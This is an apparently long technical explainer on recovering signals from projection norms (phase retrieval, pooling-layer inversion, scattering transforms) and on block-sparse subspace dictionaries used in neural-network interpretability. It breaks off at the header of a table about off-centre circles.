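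The dominance of phase in pictures depends on localized edges and on amplitudes that vary little from one picture to the next, so these results don't show that angles matter more than lengths in an arbitrary subspace. If the lengths in another kind of data vary widely and the directions hardly at all, the length is more informative. The swap still works as a test there. One can exchange the lengths of two projections, keep their directions, and see which input the result resembles.

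## When a signal can be recovered from projection lengths alone

The length of a single projection is not enough to recover a signal's position within the subspace, but the lengths of projections onto many subspaces sometimes are. Engineers call this recovery problem *phase retrieval*, because the detectors used in X-ray crystallography and similar techniques record a wave's strength but not its phase. The same mathematics shows whether a layer of pooled units has destroyed information about its input or only made that information harder to extract.

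### Why separate subspaces are not enough

Suppose G mutually orthogonal subspaces, each of dimension b, together span a space of n = Gb dimensions. The norm of a nonzero projection onto one subspace determines only that the projection lies on a particular sphere of b − 1 dimensions, so the G norms leave G(b − 1) = n − G dimensions undetermined. In the main run of independent subspace analysis, 40 norms replaced 160 responses, which left 120 dimensions undetermined.

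Recovery therefore needs many more subspaces, and they have to overlap. In the plane, for example, if |x₁| = 1 and |x₂| = 2, the input could be (1, 2), (1, −2) or the negative of either. Projection lengths are the same for x and −x, so we can recover the input only up to its overall sign. A third measurement along (1, 1), which overlaps both axes, distinguishes (1, 2) from (1, −2), since |x₁ + x₂| is 3 for the first and 1 for the second.

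### The complement property

For single filters, the absolute responses determine every real signal up to sign exactly when the filters have the *complement property*. This means that however we divide the filters into two sets, at least one set spans the space, so every vector is a weighted sum of the filters in that set. Balan, Casazza and Edidin proved this result in 2006, and *Saving phase* (Bandeira, Cahill and colleagues, 2013) gives a short proof.

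Suppose x and y produce the same absolute responses. Then each filter's responses to x and y are either equal or differ only in sign. The filters with equal responses are orthogonal to x − y, and those with opposite responses are orthogonal to x + y. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to a set that spans the space, so x = y if the first set of filters spans it, and x = −y if the second does.

Suppose that neither set spans the space. Then some non-zero vector u is orthogonal to every filter in the first set, and some non-zero v is orthogonal to every filter in the second. No filter responds to both u and v, so v + u and v − u give the same absolute responses. For example, if the filters are the two axes of the plane, each set contains one axis. Then u = (0, 2) and v = (1, 0) give the earlier pair, (1, 2) and (1, −2).

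The minimum number of filters is therefore 2n − 1, or 319 for 160 dimensions. We can split 2n − 2 filters into two sets of n − 1, and neither is large enough to span n dimensions. However we split 2n − 1 filters, one set has at least n members, which is enough if every n of the filters span the space. *Generic* filters, those without special coincidences among them, meet this condition, and filters drawn at random from a continuous distribution are generic with probability 1.

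### Norms of whole subspaces

Larger subspaces don't necessarily need more measurements, even though each norm leaves a whole sphere of possible projections instead of the two points it leaves on a line. Cahill, Casazza and colleagues (2013) showed in *Phase Retrieval By Projections* that 2n − 1 subspaces can still be enough.

The construction reduces the problem to single filters. Three orthonormal filters in three dimensions span three planes, one for each pair. If the signal's energy is 5 in the plane of filters 1 and 2, 13 in the plane of filters 2 and 3, and 10 in the plane of filters 1 and 3, the squared responses of the filters must be 1, 4 and 9. The three plane norms therefore contain the same information as the three absolute responses. Adding two filters from a second, suitably tilted basis brings the total to five measurements, which is 2n − 1 for n = 3.

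Edidin (2015), in *Projections and Phase retrieval*, found a test that works for any collection of subspaces. Write Pᵢx for the projection of x onto subspace i. The norms determine every input up to sign exactly when, for each non-zero x, the vectors P₁x, P₂x and so on span the whole space. To see why this is sufficient, suppose x and y have the same norms. Then for every i

Pᵢ(x − y) · (x + y) = |Pᵢx|² − |Pᵢy|² = 0

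so x + y is at right angles to all the vectors Pᵢ(x − y). If x and y differ, those vectors span the space, and x + y must be zero. Separate subspaces fail the test immediately, since 40 projections cannot span 160 dimensions.

Edidin proved that the projection lengths onto 2n − 1 generic subspaces always determine a signal in n dimensions up to sign, whatever the subspaces' dimensions from 1 to n − 1. When n is one more than a power of two, such as 3, 5 or 9, no smaller number works. In four dimensions, Xu found six planes that suffice, one fewer than the general rule gives, and Wang and Xu (2016), in *Generalized phase retrieval*, showed that five subspaces are too few. The minimum for other dimensions is not settled in general. *Phase retrieval by projections in R^n requires 2n-2 projections* (2020) claims a lower bound for all of them, but its heading includes a warning that the proof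 has a gap.

Cahill and colleagues proved that a collection of subspaces allows recovery exactly when the filters have the complement property for every choice of orthonormal bases, and *On phase and norm retrieval by subspaces* (2026) contains a new proof. Checking one basis of each subspace is not enough because, if two inputs have projections of equal length in a plane, some orthonormal basis of that plane also gives them equal absolute responses, namely one with an axis halfway between the two projections. The absolute responses in a learned basis may therefore determine an input even when the projection lengths do not.

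Edidin also revisits an example from Cahill and colleagues in which the projection lengths onto five subspaces of three-dimensional space determine every input, but the projection lengths onto their orthogonal complements don't. Given the input's total length, the Pythagorean theorem converts either set of projection lengths into the other, so the second set fails only because it does not determine the total length.

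### Complex signals

A signal with complex values, such as a light wave, is harder to recover because each response loses an angle instead of a sign. *Phase Retrieval* (2019), a survey, explains that the complement property is still necessary, but it is no longer sufficient. The three measurements from the plane, |x₁|, |x₂| and |x₁ + x₂|, give 1, 1 and √2 for both (1, i) and (1, −i), even though neither signal is a rotated copy of the other. Adding |x₁ − ix₂| separates them, because it gives 2 for the first and 0 for the second.

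*An algebraic characterization of injectivity in phase retrieval* (Conca, Edidin and colleagues, 2013) proved that 4n − 4 generic measurements determine every signal in n complex dimensions up to an overall phase. Bandeira and colleagues had conjectured that fewer measurements would never be enough. Vinzant disproved this in *A small frame and a certificate of its injectivity* (2015) by giving 11 vectors that are enough in four dimensions, where the formula gives 12.

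Two preprints from 2026 narrow the gap. *Nineteen vectors and their phase-retrieval injectivity in C^6* (Kim, 2026) lists 19 vectors that suffice in six dimensions, one fewer than the formula gives, and verifies them with an exact computation that others can rerun. Wang and Xu had shown that at least 18 are necessary, so the minimum is 18 or 19. *Resolution of Vinzant's Conjecture on Phase Retrieval Injectivity* (Li, 2026) proves that 4n − 5 random vectors suffice with probability below 1 in every dimension n, and that this probability falls at least as fast as 1/n. Small sets like Vinzant's therefore become rare as n grows. Generative AI produced both of Li's proofs, which makes independent checking especially desirable.

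Bandeira and colleagues also found an unexpected link between lengths and angles. A set of complex measurements determines every signal from its lengths, up to an overall phase, exactly when it determines every signal from its angles, up to a real factor, even if each angle is known only to within a half turn.

Pixel values are real, so the count for real signals applies to images. A quadrature pair can be written as one complex filter, but its norm on a real image is the length of a projection onto a plane. About 2n generic pairs therefore suffice, rather than the 4n given for complex signals.

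### A unique answer can be unstable

In the plane, a third filter at 45 degrees to the first axis gives absolute responses of 2.12 to (1, 2) and 0.71 to (1, −2). At 1 degree, the responses are 1.03 and 0.96. Either filter makes the answer unique, but with the 1-degree filter, a measurement error of 0.04 can lead to the wrong input being chosen.

A formula by Balan and Wang measures this sensitivity. For a set S of filters, let λ(S) be the smallest length that their list of responses can have when the input has length 1. It is zero if the set does not span the space. Then take the worst split of all the filters into S and its complement S′:

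A = min √(λ(S)² + λ(S′)²)

If two inputs are a distance d apart, after choosing the signs that bring them closest together, their outputs are at least A·d apart. In the example, A is 0.54 for the filter at 45 degrees and 0.012 for the one at 1 degree. The complement property requires only that A is above zero. Bruna, Szlam and LeCun extended the formula to L2 pooling in *Signal recovery from Pooling Representations* (2013) by also taking the worst choice of basis inside each subspace.

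Bandeira and colleagues proved that random Gaussian filters are stable with high probability. Localized filters, like those in vision, each cover only a small part of the signal and are likely to be unstable. Suppose an image has a pattern u on the left and a pattern v on the right, with a uniform area between them. If no filter responds appreciably to both patterns, u + v and u − v produce almost the same lengths, so it is hard to tell from the lengths whether the contrast of v has been reversed.

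In finite dimensions, uniqueness always brings some stability. But *Phase retrieval in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces* (2016) proves that no single constant A can cover all signals in an infinite-dimensional space. For a signal with very many dimensions, a uniqueness theorem is therefore only weak evidence that recovery is stable, unless it comes with a value for A.

### Finding the answer

Even a unique and stable answer may be hard to compute. With single filters, a program could pick 160 that form a basis, try every combination of signs, and check each resulting input against the remaining filters. Ignoring the overall sign, there are 2¹⁵⁹ combinations, or about 7 × 10⁴⁷. According to *Phase retrieval from very few measurements* (2013), recovery is computationally hard with only n + 1 measurements, even though that many can determine almost every real signal.

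More measurements make the problem easier. Energies are quadratic in x but linear in the matrix X = xxᵀ, which contains all the products xᵢxⱼ, so we solve for X instead of x. In the plane example, x₁² = 1, x₂² = 4 and (x₁ + x₂)² = 9. Since (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂, the product x₁x₂ must be 2. This completes X, which determines x up to sign.

Bachoc and Ehler (2012), in *Signal reconstruction from the magnitude of subspace components*, derived an explicit formula of this kind for subspaces. The formula needs at least n(n + 1)/2 subspaces, the number of different entries in xxᵀ, which is 12,880 for 160 dimensions. With fewer subspaces, many matrices fit the linear equations. But xxᵀ also has no negative eigenvalues, and standard semidefinite programming software can search for a matrix that satisfies both conditions. Bachoc and Ehler proved that if the subspaces are random and their number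 is a large enough multiple of n, xxᵀ is very probably the only such matrix. The multiple may depend on the dimension of the subspaces but not on n.

A version of the method also tolerates noise. The error in the recovered signal is at most a constant times the average error in the energies, divided by the length of the signal. In a test with a 128-dimensional signal and 768 subspaces of dimension 10 or 20, the reconstruction was visually indistinguishable from the original. In smaller tests, with 6 to 12 dimensions and few subspaces, single filters did worse than larger subspaces, and subspaces with about a quarter of the signal's dimension worked best. Pooling over several directions can therefore make a fixed number of measurements more informative.

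### Recovering the input of a pooling layer

Bruna and colleagues applied these ideas to network layers that filter an input and then pool the responses in groups. They treat the pooled value as representing what is present and the direction within the pool as representing where it is, much as Hinton and colleagues separate presence from pose. With enough overlapping pooled values, it is possible to recover where it is as well.

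For random filters, Bruna and colleagues proved that 2n − 1 pools suffice with L2 pooling and 4n with L1 or max pooling, whatever the size of the pools. The 4n figure is a sufficient condition derived from a bound they think is probably loose, so it does not show that L1 and max pooling lose more information. Max pooling is harder to analyse because the winning filter in each pool, the one with the largest absolute response, can change with the input. If two inputs have the same winners, the layer outputs the absolute responses of the same filters for both, and the complement property applies to those filters. If the winners differ, the proof has to compare two different sets of filters.

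Many networks also set negative responses to zero before pooling. This can remove the overall sign ambiguity, since x and −x activate different filters. Without pooling, such a layer needs at least 2n filters to recover x, because the filters active for x must span the space, and so must those active for −x.

To recover inputs in practice, Bruna and colleagues adapted an algorithm that Gerchberg and Saxton published in 1972:

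1. Start with a guess and compute all its filter responses.
2. In each pool, keep the direction of the responses but rescale them to the measured norm.
3. Find the input whose responses come closest to the rescaled ones, and repeat from there.

The algorithm can be used with L1, L2 and max pooling, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right answer, even when the answer is unique. In experiments with pools of two filters, all three kinds of pooling were about equally hard to invert. Setting negative responses to zero made recovery easier when the algorithm started from a random guess. Bruna and colleagues caution that a different algorithm might change both results.

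### Wavelet envelopes and model complex cells

Applying a quadrature pair at every position produces a sequence of norms called the *wavelet modulus*, or envelope. Keeping these norms for several stripe widths and orientations gives far more numbers than separate subspaces do. For example, the steerable pyramid with four orientations has 16/3 coefficients per pixel. Giving each coefficient a quadrature partner and keeping only the norm of each pair would give about 5.3 norms per pixel, well above the 2 that generic subspaces need.

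But this count does not prove that an image can be recovered from model complex cells. The planes are shifted, rotated and resized copies of each other, so they are not generic. One would have to check Edidin's condition for them directly. Most of the planes also involve only a small part of the image. Units tuned to wide stripes link distant parts, but where their responses are weak, the relative contrast of those parts remains uncertain.

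In the four-pixel row, a second unit can recover position information that the first loses. The norm for the plane of w₁ and w₂ is the same wherever the edge sits, but the output of the second unit, which pools the Haar wavelet's two fine-detail filters, alternates between 0 and 4 as the edge shifts. Edges two pixels apart are negatives of each other, so no projection length can distinguish them. If we know that the input is one of the four edges, the two norms identify its position up to this ambiguity.

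The second unit supplies the position because its norm is not invariant to the shift. In general, if a set of norms determines every input up to sign, reversing the sign is the only change that leaves all the norms the same. Each unit may still be nearly invariant to small changes. Bruna and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not address how to balance invariance against preserving information.

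The *scattering transform*, which Mallat introduced in 2012, strikes this balance by averaging each envelope over a wide window and separately measuring how the envelope varied. The averaging makes the result tolerant of shifts. The envelopes (2, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 0, 4, 0) have the same average, but a second filter, (½, −½, ½, −½), gives 0 for the first and 4 for the second. The transform takes the modulus of these second-stage responses, averages them, and can continue in the same way.

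The width of the averaging window determines how much of the signal is preserved. Suppose a signal has 256 samples and is analyzed with one wavelet for each of eight octaves. Averaging over its whole length gives one overall mean, 8 first-stage averages and, if each envelope passes only through wavelets coarser than its own, 28 second-stage averages. These 37 numbers cannot determine every signal of 256 samples. Shorter windows keep more numbers but make them less tolerant to shifts.

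### What prior knowledge changes

All the minimum counts apply to collections that must work for every possible input. If we know something about the input in advance, fewer measurements may be enough. In the plane, for example, |x₁| = 1 and |x₂| = 2 determine x if we know that both coordinates are positive.

Knowing that the input is sparse, meaning that only a few of its coordinates are non-zero, has a larger effect. Suppose that x and y each have at most k non-zero coordinates, in positions we don't know. Then x − y and x + y involve at most 2k coordinates between them, so the proof of the complement property needs the filters to span only those 2k dimensions, and 2(2k) − 1 = 4k − 1 generic filters are enough. With 160 dimensions and 5 non-zero coordinates, 19 absolute responses determine the input up to sign, instead of 319. This argument does not show that 19 is the minimum, and it gives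 no algorithm for recovering the input. An exhaustive search would have to consider about 820 million ways to choose 5 coordinates out of 160.

Examples of typical inputs can also help with recovery. For each unknown input, Bruna and colleagues found the ten training examples with the most similar pooled outputs and started their algorithm from the main direction those examples shared. They compared the results with those of a general phase-retrieval method that used no examples. The scores are average squared cosines of the angle between the true and recovered inputs, where 1 is perfect.

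| Inputs | Dimensions | Pools used | Generic pools needed for every input | Score with examples | Score without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 130 | 199 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Image patches | 256 | 330 | 511 | 0.97 | 0.39 |

Recovery succeeded with about a third fewer pools than generic subspaces need to determine every input uniquely. This does not contradict the theorems, because there may be other inputs with the same norms that don't look like digits or photographs. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the examples from that of the algorithm, but on random data, which had no structure to learn, the general method performed better. The examples evidently helped to bring the starting guess close to the right answer.

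## Subspace latents that are gated by their length

In 2026, interpretability researchers built subspace dictionaries that use the length of a projection only to decide which subspaces to switch on. These dictionaries also keep the projection's coordinates, so they don't have to recover them from lengths. Researchers designed them to address a weakness of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a widely used tool for breaking a network's activations into readable parts. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for an input. An SAE rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, usually with non-negative coefficients.

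### How a sparse autoencoder splits a circle

Suppose a network represents the day of the week as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE uses one direction at a time for this feature. With seven evenly spaced directions, the SAE reconstructs a point halfway between two of them with an error of 0.43. Keeping the error below 0.05 takes 63 directions, and each of them looks like a separate feature. Three directions, used two at a time, could represent every point exactly, but they would take up two of the few directions that an SAE can have active at once.

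Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for this splitting in the language model Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations for days, years, colours and temperatures form smooth curves and surfaces. They trained SAEs of five designs and found that reconstructing one of these features took many more directions than its subspace has dimensions. Among the directions for years, some responded to the final digit, repeating every ten years, while others represented the decade. They call this mixture of overlapping, partly redundant directions *dilution*.

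Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that some splitting is unavoidable. Suppose a feature fills at least a patch of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and the SAE can use at most k directions for it at once, with k less than d. To keep the error below ε, the number of directions must grow at least in proportion to

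(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

If only one direction is used at a time, halving the permitted error doubles this bound for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere in three dimensions.

The L1 penalty, a common training penalty on the sum of the absolute coefficients, also encourages splitting, even when there is no limit on active directions. A point of length 5 midway between two orthonormal directions has coefficients of about 3.54 each, which sum to 7.07. An extra direction through the point would represent it with a single coefficient of 5, so adding that direction lowers the penalty even though the first two already span the plane. The proof doesn't apply to SAEs that keep only the largest coefficients.

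### Selecting whole blocks

The block-sparse featurizer of Fel and colleagues gives each latent, or *block*, b directions instead of one. It processes an activation in four steps:

1. Compute b coordinates for every block with a learned linear encoder.
2. Compute the norm of each block's coordinates.
3. Keep the k blocks with the largest norms and set the coordinates of all the others to zero.
4. Multiply the remaining coordinates by their blocks' decoder directions and add up the results.

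Training adjusts the directions to make the sum as close as possible to the original activation.

For example, three two-dimensional blocks might have coordinates (3, 4), (−1, 0.5) and (0, −6), with norms of 5, 1.12 and 6. If k is 2, the featurizer drops the second block and passes on the numbers 3, 4, 0 and −6. An energy model would output only the norms or their squares. The featurizer uses the norms to select blocks, and the coordinates of each selected block give the activation's position in that block's subspace. The coordinates can be negative, because setting negative values to zero would restrict a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane.

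The gate uses the norm partly because rotating the basis inside a block doesn't change it. Fel and colleagues also derive this choice from a probability model. Each block is off with some fixed probability. If it is on, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere within a ball, and the activation is the sum of the active blocks' contributions plus noise. The most probable set of coordinates for an activation x then minimizes

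½|x − x̂|² + λ · (number of active blocks)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ is the cost of switching on a block. The cost is the same wherever the projection lies inside the ball. If the blocks are orthogonal to each other, switching one on reduces the squared error by its energy, so it should be on exactly when its projection norm exceeds √(2λ). In a large dictionary the blocks overlap, and finding the best set is computationally hard in general. Ranking the blocks by norm is a fast approximation.

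Fel and colleagues built three versions. The *Vanilla* version learns its encoder and decoder separately. The *Grassmannian* version makes the directions in each block orthonormal and uses the same directions to encode and decode, with one learned scale factor for the whole dictionary. The *Group Lasso* version has no fixed k. It multiplies each block's coordinates z by

max(1 − θ/|z|, 0)

where θ is a threshold learned for that block, and training adds a penalty on the sum of the norms. With θ = 2, the coordinates (3, 4) shrink to (1.8, 2.4), which point in the same direction, while (−1, 0.5) becomes zero.

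Only the Grassmannian gate ranks blocks by their true projection norms. The other two versions rank them by the norm of the encoder's output. If training stretches one coordinate and shrinks the matching decoder direction, the block's contribution stays the same but its norm changes. The Vanilla version limits this effect by capping the overall size of each block's decoder.

### Recovery of known features

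To test whether training finds the right subspaces, Fel and colleagues generated artificial activations from 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half of the features were straight segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each of the 300,000 training examples was a sum of four features. For each feature, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured R², the share of the feature's variance that the block alone reconstructed.

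The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97. An ordinary SAE scored about 0.53, even though the test allowed it one direction for each dimension of a feature's subspace. A method given the true subspaces reached 0.99. The artificial data follow the block model exactly and contain no noise, so these scores show that training can find such blocks if they exist, not that real networks contain them.

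Two other recent methods with multi-dimensional units did worse on the same data. One, SMixAE, improved from 0.71 to 0.85 when Fel and colleagues allowed negative coordinates and selected blocks separately for each example. The other, a mixture of factor analysers, assumes that each activation comes from a single subspace. It scored 0.38, but adding contributions from several of its learned subspaces raised this to 0.88. This suggests that the method had found useful subspaces but combined them wrongly.

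### Block size in an image model

DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, has no known list of features to compare with. Reconstruction can't determine the best block size either, because larger blocks always reconstruct better. Fel and colleagues therefore measured *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a given accuracy. This total includes the list of active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary.

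Grouping directions into blocks shortens the list of active units. With 8,192 three-dimensional blocks, it takes 164 bits to specify which 16 are active. Specifying 48 active directions individually out of the same 24,576 would take 497 bits. Larger blocks also leave a smaller remainder, but they have more coordinates to transmit.

For the Grassmannian version, the description was shortest with two to four dimensions per block, and blocks always gave a shorter description than single directions. These comparisons held the number of latents and the number of active latents fixed, so the SAE had fewer directions in total than the block models. The best size for the Vanilla version was between one and three dimensions. Description length changed little near the best sizes, and Fel and colleagues consider the advantage of blocks more reliable than any particular size.

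Fel and colleagues also measured how many of its dimensions a block uses. The *stable rank* is the total variation of a block's coordinates divided by the variation along its strongest direction. For a block with b dimensions, it is 1 if all the variation lies along one line and b if the variation is equal in every direction. The average stable rank levelled off near 3, even for blocks with 16 dimensions, which led them to describe DINOv3's features as roughly three-dimensional on average.

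This number depends on how it is measured. The effective rank, which gives more weight to weak directions, was about 10 for 16-dimensional blocks in the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions. A typical large block therefore seems to have a few strong directions and several weaker ones. It is unclear from the data whether the weaker ones belong to the same feature.

### Subspace latents in language models

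Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would not work well if applied directly to language or video. They expect hierarchical or temporal structure to need other kinds of units. Dalili and Mahdavi nevertheless applied a similar norm gate to two language models, in what they call a subspace-aware SAE.

Their version adds a penalty that reduces the number of dimensions a group uses. A group's encoder and decoder together form a matrix that turns an activation into the group's contribution. The penalty is the sum of this matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches inputs along its main axes. In a test with artificial features, groups that represented a one-dimensional feature had an effective rank of 7.1 without the penalty and 4.2 with it, so the penalty removed only part of the excess. For eight-dimensional features, the rank stayed at 7.9.

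Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution under this objective uses a single group for a feature, provided that

- the feature occurs alone and without noise,
- its activations evenly cover a whole sphere of radius t in a subspace of d dimensions, with d at least 2,
- only one group can be active at a time, and each group has at least d dimensions,
- the weight of the penalty lies between 0 and t²/d.

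The same group then handles almost every input, and its matrix spans the feature's subspace. Any sizeable part of the sphere varies in all d directions, so a second group would need its own full set of dimensions and would incur the penalty again. The theorem describes the best possible solution, which training may not reach. Seven clusters of weekday activations would not cover a circle evenly, and the theorem does not establish what happens when an activation contains several features.

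The main experiment used GPT-2 Small. The subspace-aware SAE had 4,096 six-dimensional groups, with 20 groups active at a time. Dalili and Mahdavi compared it with three kinds of ordinary SAE that had the same number of directions and the same target of 120 active coordinates. Some of the measures concern *absorption*, which occurs when the main latents for a feature are only weakly active or inactive and other latents represent it instead.

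| Measure | Best ordinary SAE | Subspace-aware SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance kept when reconstructions replace activations | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Full absorption of a word's first letter | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption of concept families, such as weekdays or colours | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting the family member, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Score of automatically written explanations | 88.4% | 83.2% |

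The test of family members is the fairest evidence for groups because it allowed each method up to six directions. The family absorption measure compares a whole group with single SAE directions, which may favour larger units. Reducing the groups from six dimensions to two raised this absorption to 43.4%, close to that of the best ordinary SAE. The explanation score may be lower because several related values are hard to describe in one sentence.

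In Mistral-7B, a larger language model, full first-letter absorption fell from 17.0% to 4.4% and mean absorption from 66.1% to 25.9%. The baseline was an SAE from earlier work, so training conditions were not matched. In one group, the average activations for the twelve months formed a ring in calendar order, whereas in the SAE the largest contributions to the months came from 12 separate latents. These results weaken the objection that blocks don't suit language, at least for calendar terms and similar families, but the objection still partly holds because of the losses in reconstruction and explanation.

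### Features split between two blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the Grassmannian version on similar artificial data and found that it can still split features. They used 256 three-dimensional blocks for 128 features, with k equal to the number of features in each example. The average R² was 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE of the same size. Fel and colleagues had reported higher scores, but those came from the best settings in a sweep. Grouping the SAE's directions after training raised its score to 0.65, or to 0.59 when some features tended to occur together. The Grassmannian version scored 0.77 with or without this co-occurrence.

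In ten training runs with different random seeds, each feature either reached an R² of 0.8 with one or two blocks or failed to reach it even with eight. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none was inherently too complicated for one block. When two blocks shared a feature, they usually covered nearly orthogonal parts of it. This puts the feature at a disadvantage in the gate, because each block competes with only part of the feature's strength. For example, a projection of length 5 could be split between two orthogonal blocks as parts of length 4 and 3.

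The split develops early in training. Both blocks begin to respond to the feature at about the same time, become more alike for a while, and then drift apart until they are almost orthogonal. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that small initial differences grow because each block learns from the examples on which it fires, but they don't consider the cause settled. Doubling or halving the number of blocks did not prevent splitting. Raising k from 4 to 8 made splitting worse, so that it affected every feature.

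Their remedy, *Tournament Top-K*, changes how the gate chooses blocks during training:

1. Go through the blocks from the largest norm to the smallest.
2. Accept a block unless its directions overlap by more than 0.1 with those of a block already accepted.
3. If they do, skip the new block and credit the accepted one with a win.
4. Stop when k blocks have been accepted.

If the overlap between two blocks exceeds 0.5, the block with more wins excludes the other whenever the two compete from then on. This competition starts only after about 16 passes through the data, because many blocks overlap at first and later learn different features.

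Two blocks that share a feature can no longer divide it within one example, so each learns to reconstruct the whole feature. Their overlap then rises past 0.5, and one of them permanently takes over the feature. On artificial data with correlated features, the share of well-recovered features rose from 0.77 to 0.90. Real features may overlap without being the same, and this test doesn't show how the rule would treat them. Jerpelea and Ananthram found most features split among several blocks in two real models, DINOv3 and CLIP (which is trained on images and captions).

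### Merged features and mixed sizes

Blocks can also combine unrelated features. Jerpelea and Ananthram found up to three one-dimensional features in one three-dimensional block. The gate counts active blocks, not dimensions, so three features in one block count as only one active block even when they occur together.

Extending blocks to *crosscoders*, which describe the activations of two models with one shared set of latents, led to a similar problem. A single block often held a feature found only in the first model and an unrelated one found only in the second, and each model's decoder used different coordinates of the block. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer.

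Matching the size of each block to its feature should reduce merging, so Jerpelea and Ananthram trained a dictionary with 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional blocks. The gate selected the larger blocks too often, so they represented most of the straight segments, and the curved features were poorly recovered. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's dimension gave the one-dimensional blocks too much of an advantage instead. Noise alone can produce this reversal.

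In the probability model of Fel and colleagues, the penalty for switching on a block increases with the block's dimension, which suggests a different correction. But subtracting a penalty proportional to dimension from each norm also failed, as did replacing the top-k gate with learned thresholds. A good assignment of features to blocks would have given a lower error than equal-sized blocks, so the problem is at least partly in training. Once a feature settles in a block of the wrong size, moving it would raise the error for a long time before lowering it.

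### Guiding blocks with object labels

Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, tried to prevent splitting by using information about which parts of an image belong together during training. They kept the Vanilla architecture and trained it on DINOv3 activations from photographs in which people had outlined the objects. For each category, they initialized one block with the strongest directions among the object's patches. After a period of ordinary training, they also trained one block assigned to the category to reconstruct the difference between object and background activations, and the norm of an assigned block to predict which patches contain the object. The featurizer needs no outlines after training.

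The table compares stages of the method with 4,096 blocks of 12 dimensions. *Capture* is the share of the object-background difference that one block reconstructs. *Localization* measures how well a block's norm ranks object patches above background patches.

| Training | Capture | Localization | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 21.4% | 51.7% | 80.4% |
| With starting directions from outlines | 23.6% | 68.6% | 79.6% |
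| With object objectives at fixed weights | 42.3% | 74.6% | 77.3% |
| With adaptive weights (full method) | 42.8% | 74.8% | 76.9% |

The starting directions mainly improve localization, while the object objectives account for most of the gain in capture. The assigned block still captures less than half of the difference between object and background, and overall reconstruction gets slightly worse.

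Chang and Krutsylo also asked language models whether pairs of image patches that strongly activated a block showed the same specific object, part or material. With 75 blocks, one model answered yes for 93.4% of pairs under the full method, 83.4% under SLiCS, another method that uses labels, and 59.9% under the Vanilla version. A Vanilla version with the object objectives but without the special starting directions reached 67.9%. A second model gave lower scores but also ranked the full method first. No comparable human ratings support these figures.

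Some of the benefit extended to categories whose labels were not used in training. For these, the best single block detected the object in 66.1% of the images that contained it, compared with 57.2% for the Vanilla version, both at a false-alarm rate of about 5%. In the artificial-feature test, every block assigned to a known feature reached an R² above 0.90.

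## Reading a gated subspace latent by its length alone

The gate selects a block by its norm, but Fel and colleagues propose interpreting the block by both its norm and its position inside the subspace. The norm shows how strongly a feature is present, and they display it on an image as a single-colour heatmap. To show the position, they collect everything the block contributes to the reconstructions of the inputs that activate it. They then find the principal components of these contributions, the orthogonal directions that capture most of their energy. The coordinates along the first three components set the amounts of red, green and blue in a second picture. For a block that responds to rabbit faces, the heatmap highlights the face, and the colours in the second picture distinguish the nose from the eyes.

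Some current work uses only the norm to read a latent. For example, Chang and Krutsylo detect objects from block norms alone and judge what a block means from the six images in which it responds most strongly.

### Comparing coordinates between training runs

A block's raw coordinates depend on the arbitrary basis that training reached. Suppose one run places Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), and a second run places them at (0, 1) and (0.78, 0.62). Both runs have learned the same arrangement, but "the first coordinate is large on Mondays" is true only of the first run. Principal components remove much of this ambiguity, but the sign of each component is still arbitrary. On a full circle, the first two components also capture equal energy, so any rotation of them is equally valid.

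If both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, the simplest solution is to compare the contributions themselves, which are vectors in the network's activation space. Between different networks, the coordinates need alignment. Let zᵢ and zᵢ′ be the coordinates that the two blocks give to the same input i. One looks for the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes

Σᵢ |Qzᵢ − zᵢ′|²

and then checks the agreement on inputs that played no part in the fit. If the encoders can also stretch the coordinates, as in the Vanilla version, a rotation may not be enough.

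The first step is to find which blocks correspond. Jerpelea and Ananthram matched the blocks of two training runs by when they fired, which requires no coordinates. The matching was close to one-to-one, except for blocks whose features tended to split. A match shows that two blocks detect the same feature, but not that they arrange its values in the same way.

### Seven weekdays on a centred circle

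Suppose a two-dimensional block places the seven days of the week at equal angles on a circle of radius 1 around zero. Monday is at 0 degrees, and each later day is 51.4 degrees further round. All seven have a norm of 1, so from the norm alone we can tell that a day of the week is present, but not which day.

The mean of the seven points is zero. Rotating the set by one day gives the same set, so the rotation must leave the mean in place, and zero is the only point it leaves in place. This affects *steering*, which in interpretability means changing an activation while the network runs in order to change its output. A common method adds a feature's mean contribution, multiplied by some strength. When the seven days are equally common in the examples, this adds nothing at any strength. If Monday occurs twice as often as each other day, the mean is an eighth of the Monday vector, and the method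 pushes every input towards Monday.

Moving every day forward by one requires a rotation, because adding the difference between two days gives the next day only from the right starting point. The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding it to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22), which has a norm of 1.76. The angle falls from 154 degrees to 136, so the step moves Thursday back towards Wednesday and makes the vector much longer.

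### A circle that is off centre

Now shift the circle within its plane, so that its centre lies at a distance of 2 from zero. If θ is the position on the circle, measured from the point furthest from zero, the norm is

√(5 + 4 cos θ)

and runs from 1 to 3. Shifting the circle at right angles to its plane, which takes a third dimension, has a different effect.

| Position θ | Norm, centred circle | Norm, shifted within the plane | Norm, shifted at right angles |
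|---|---|---|---|
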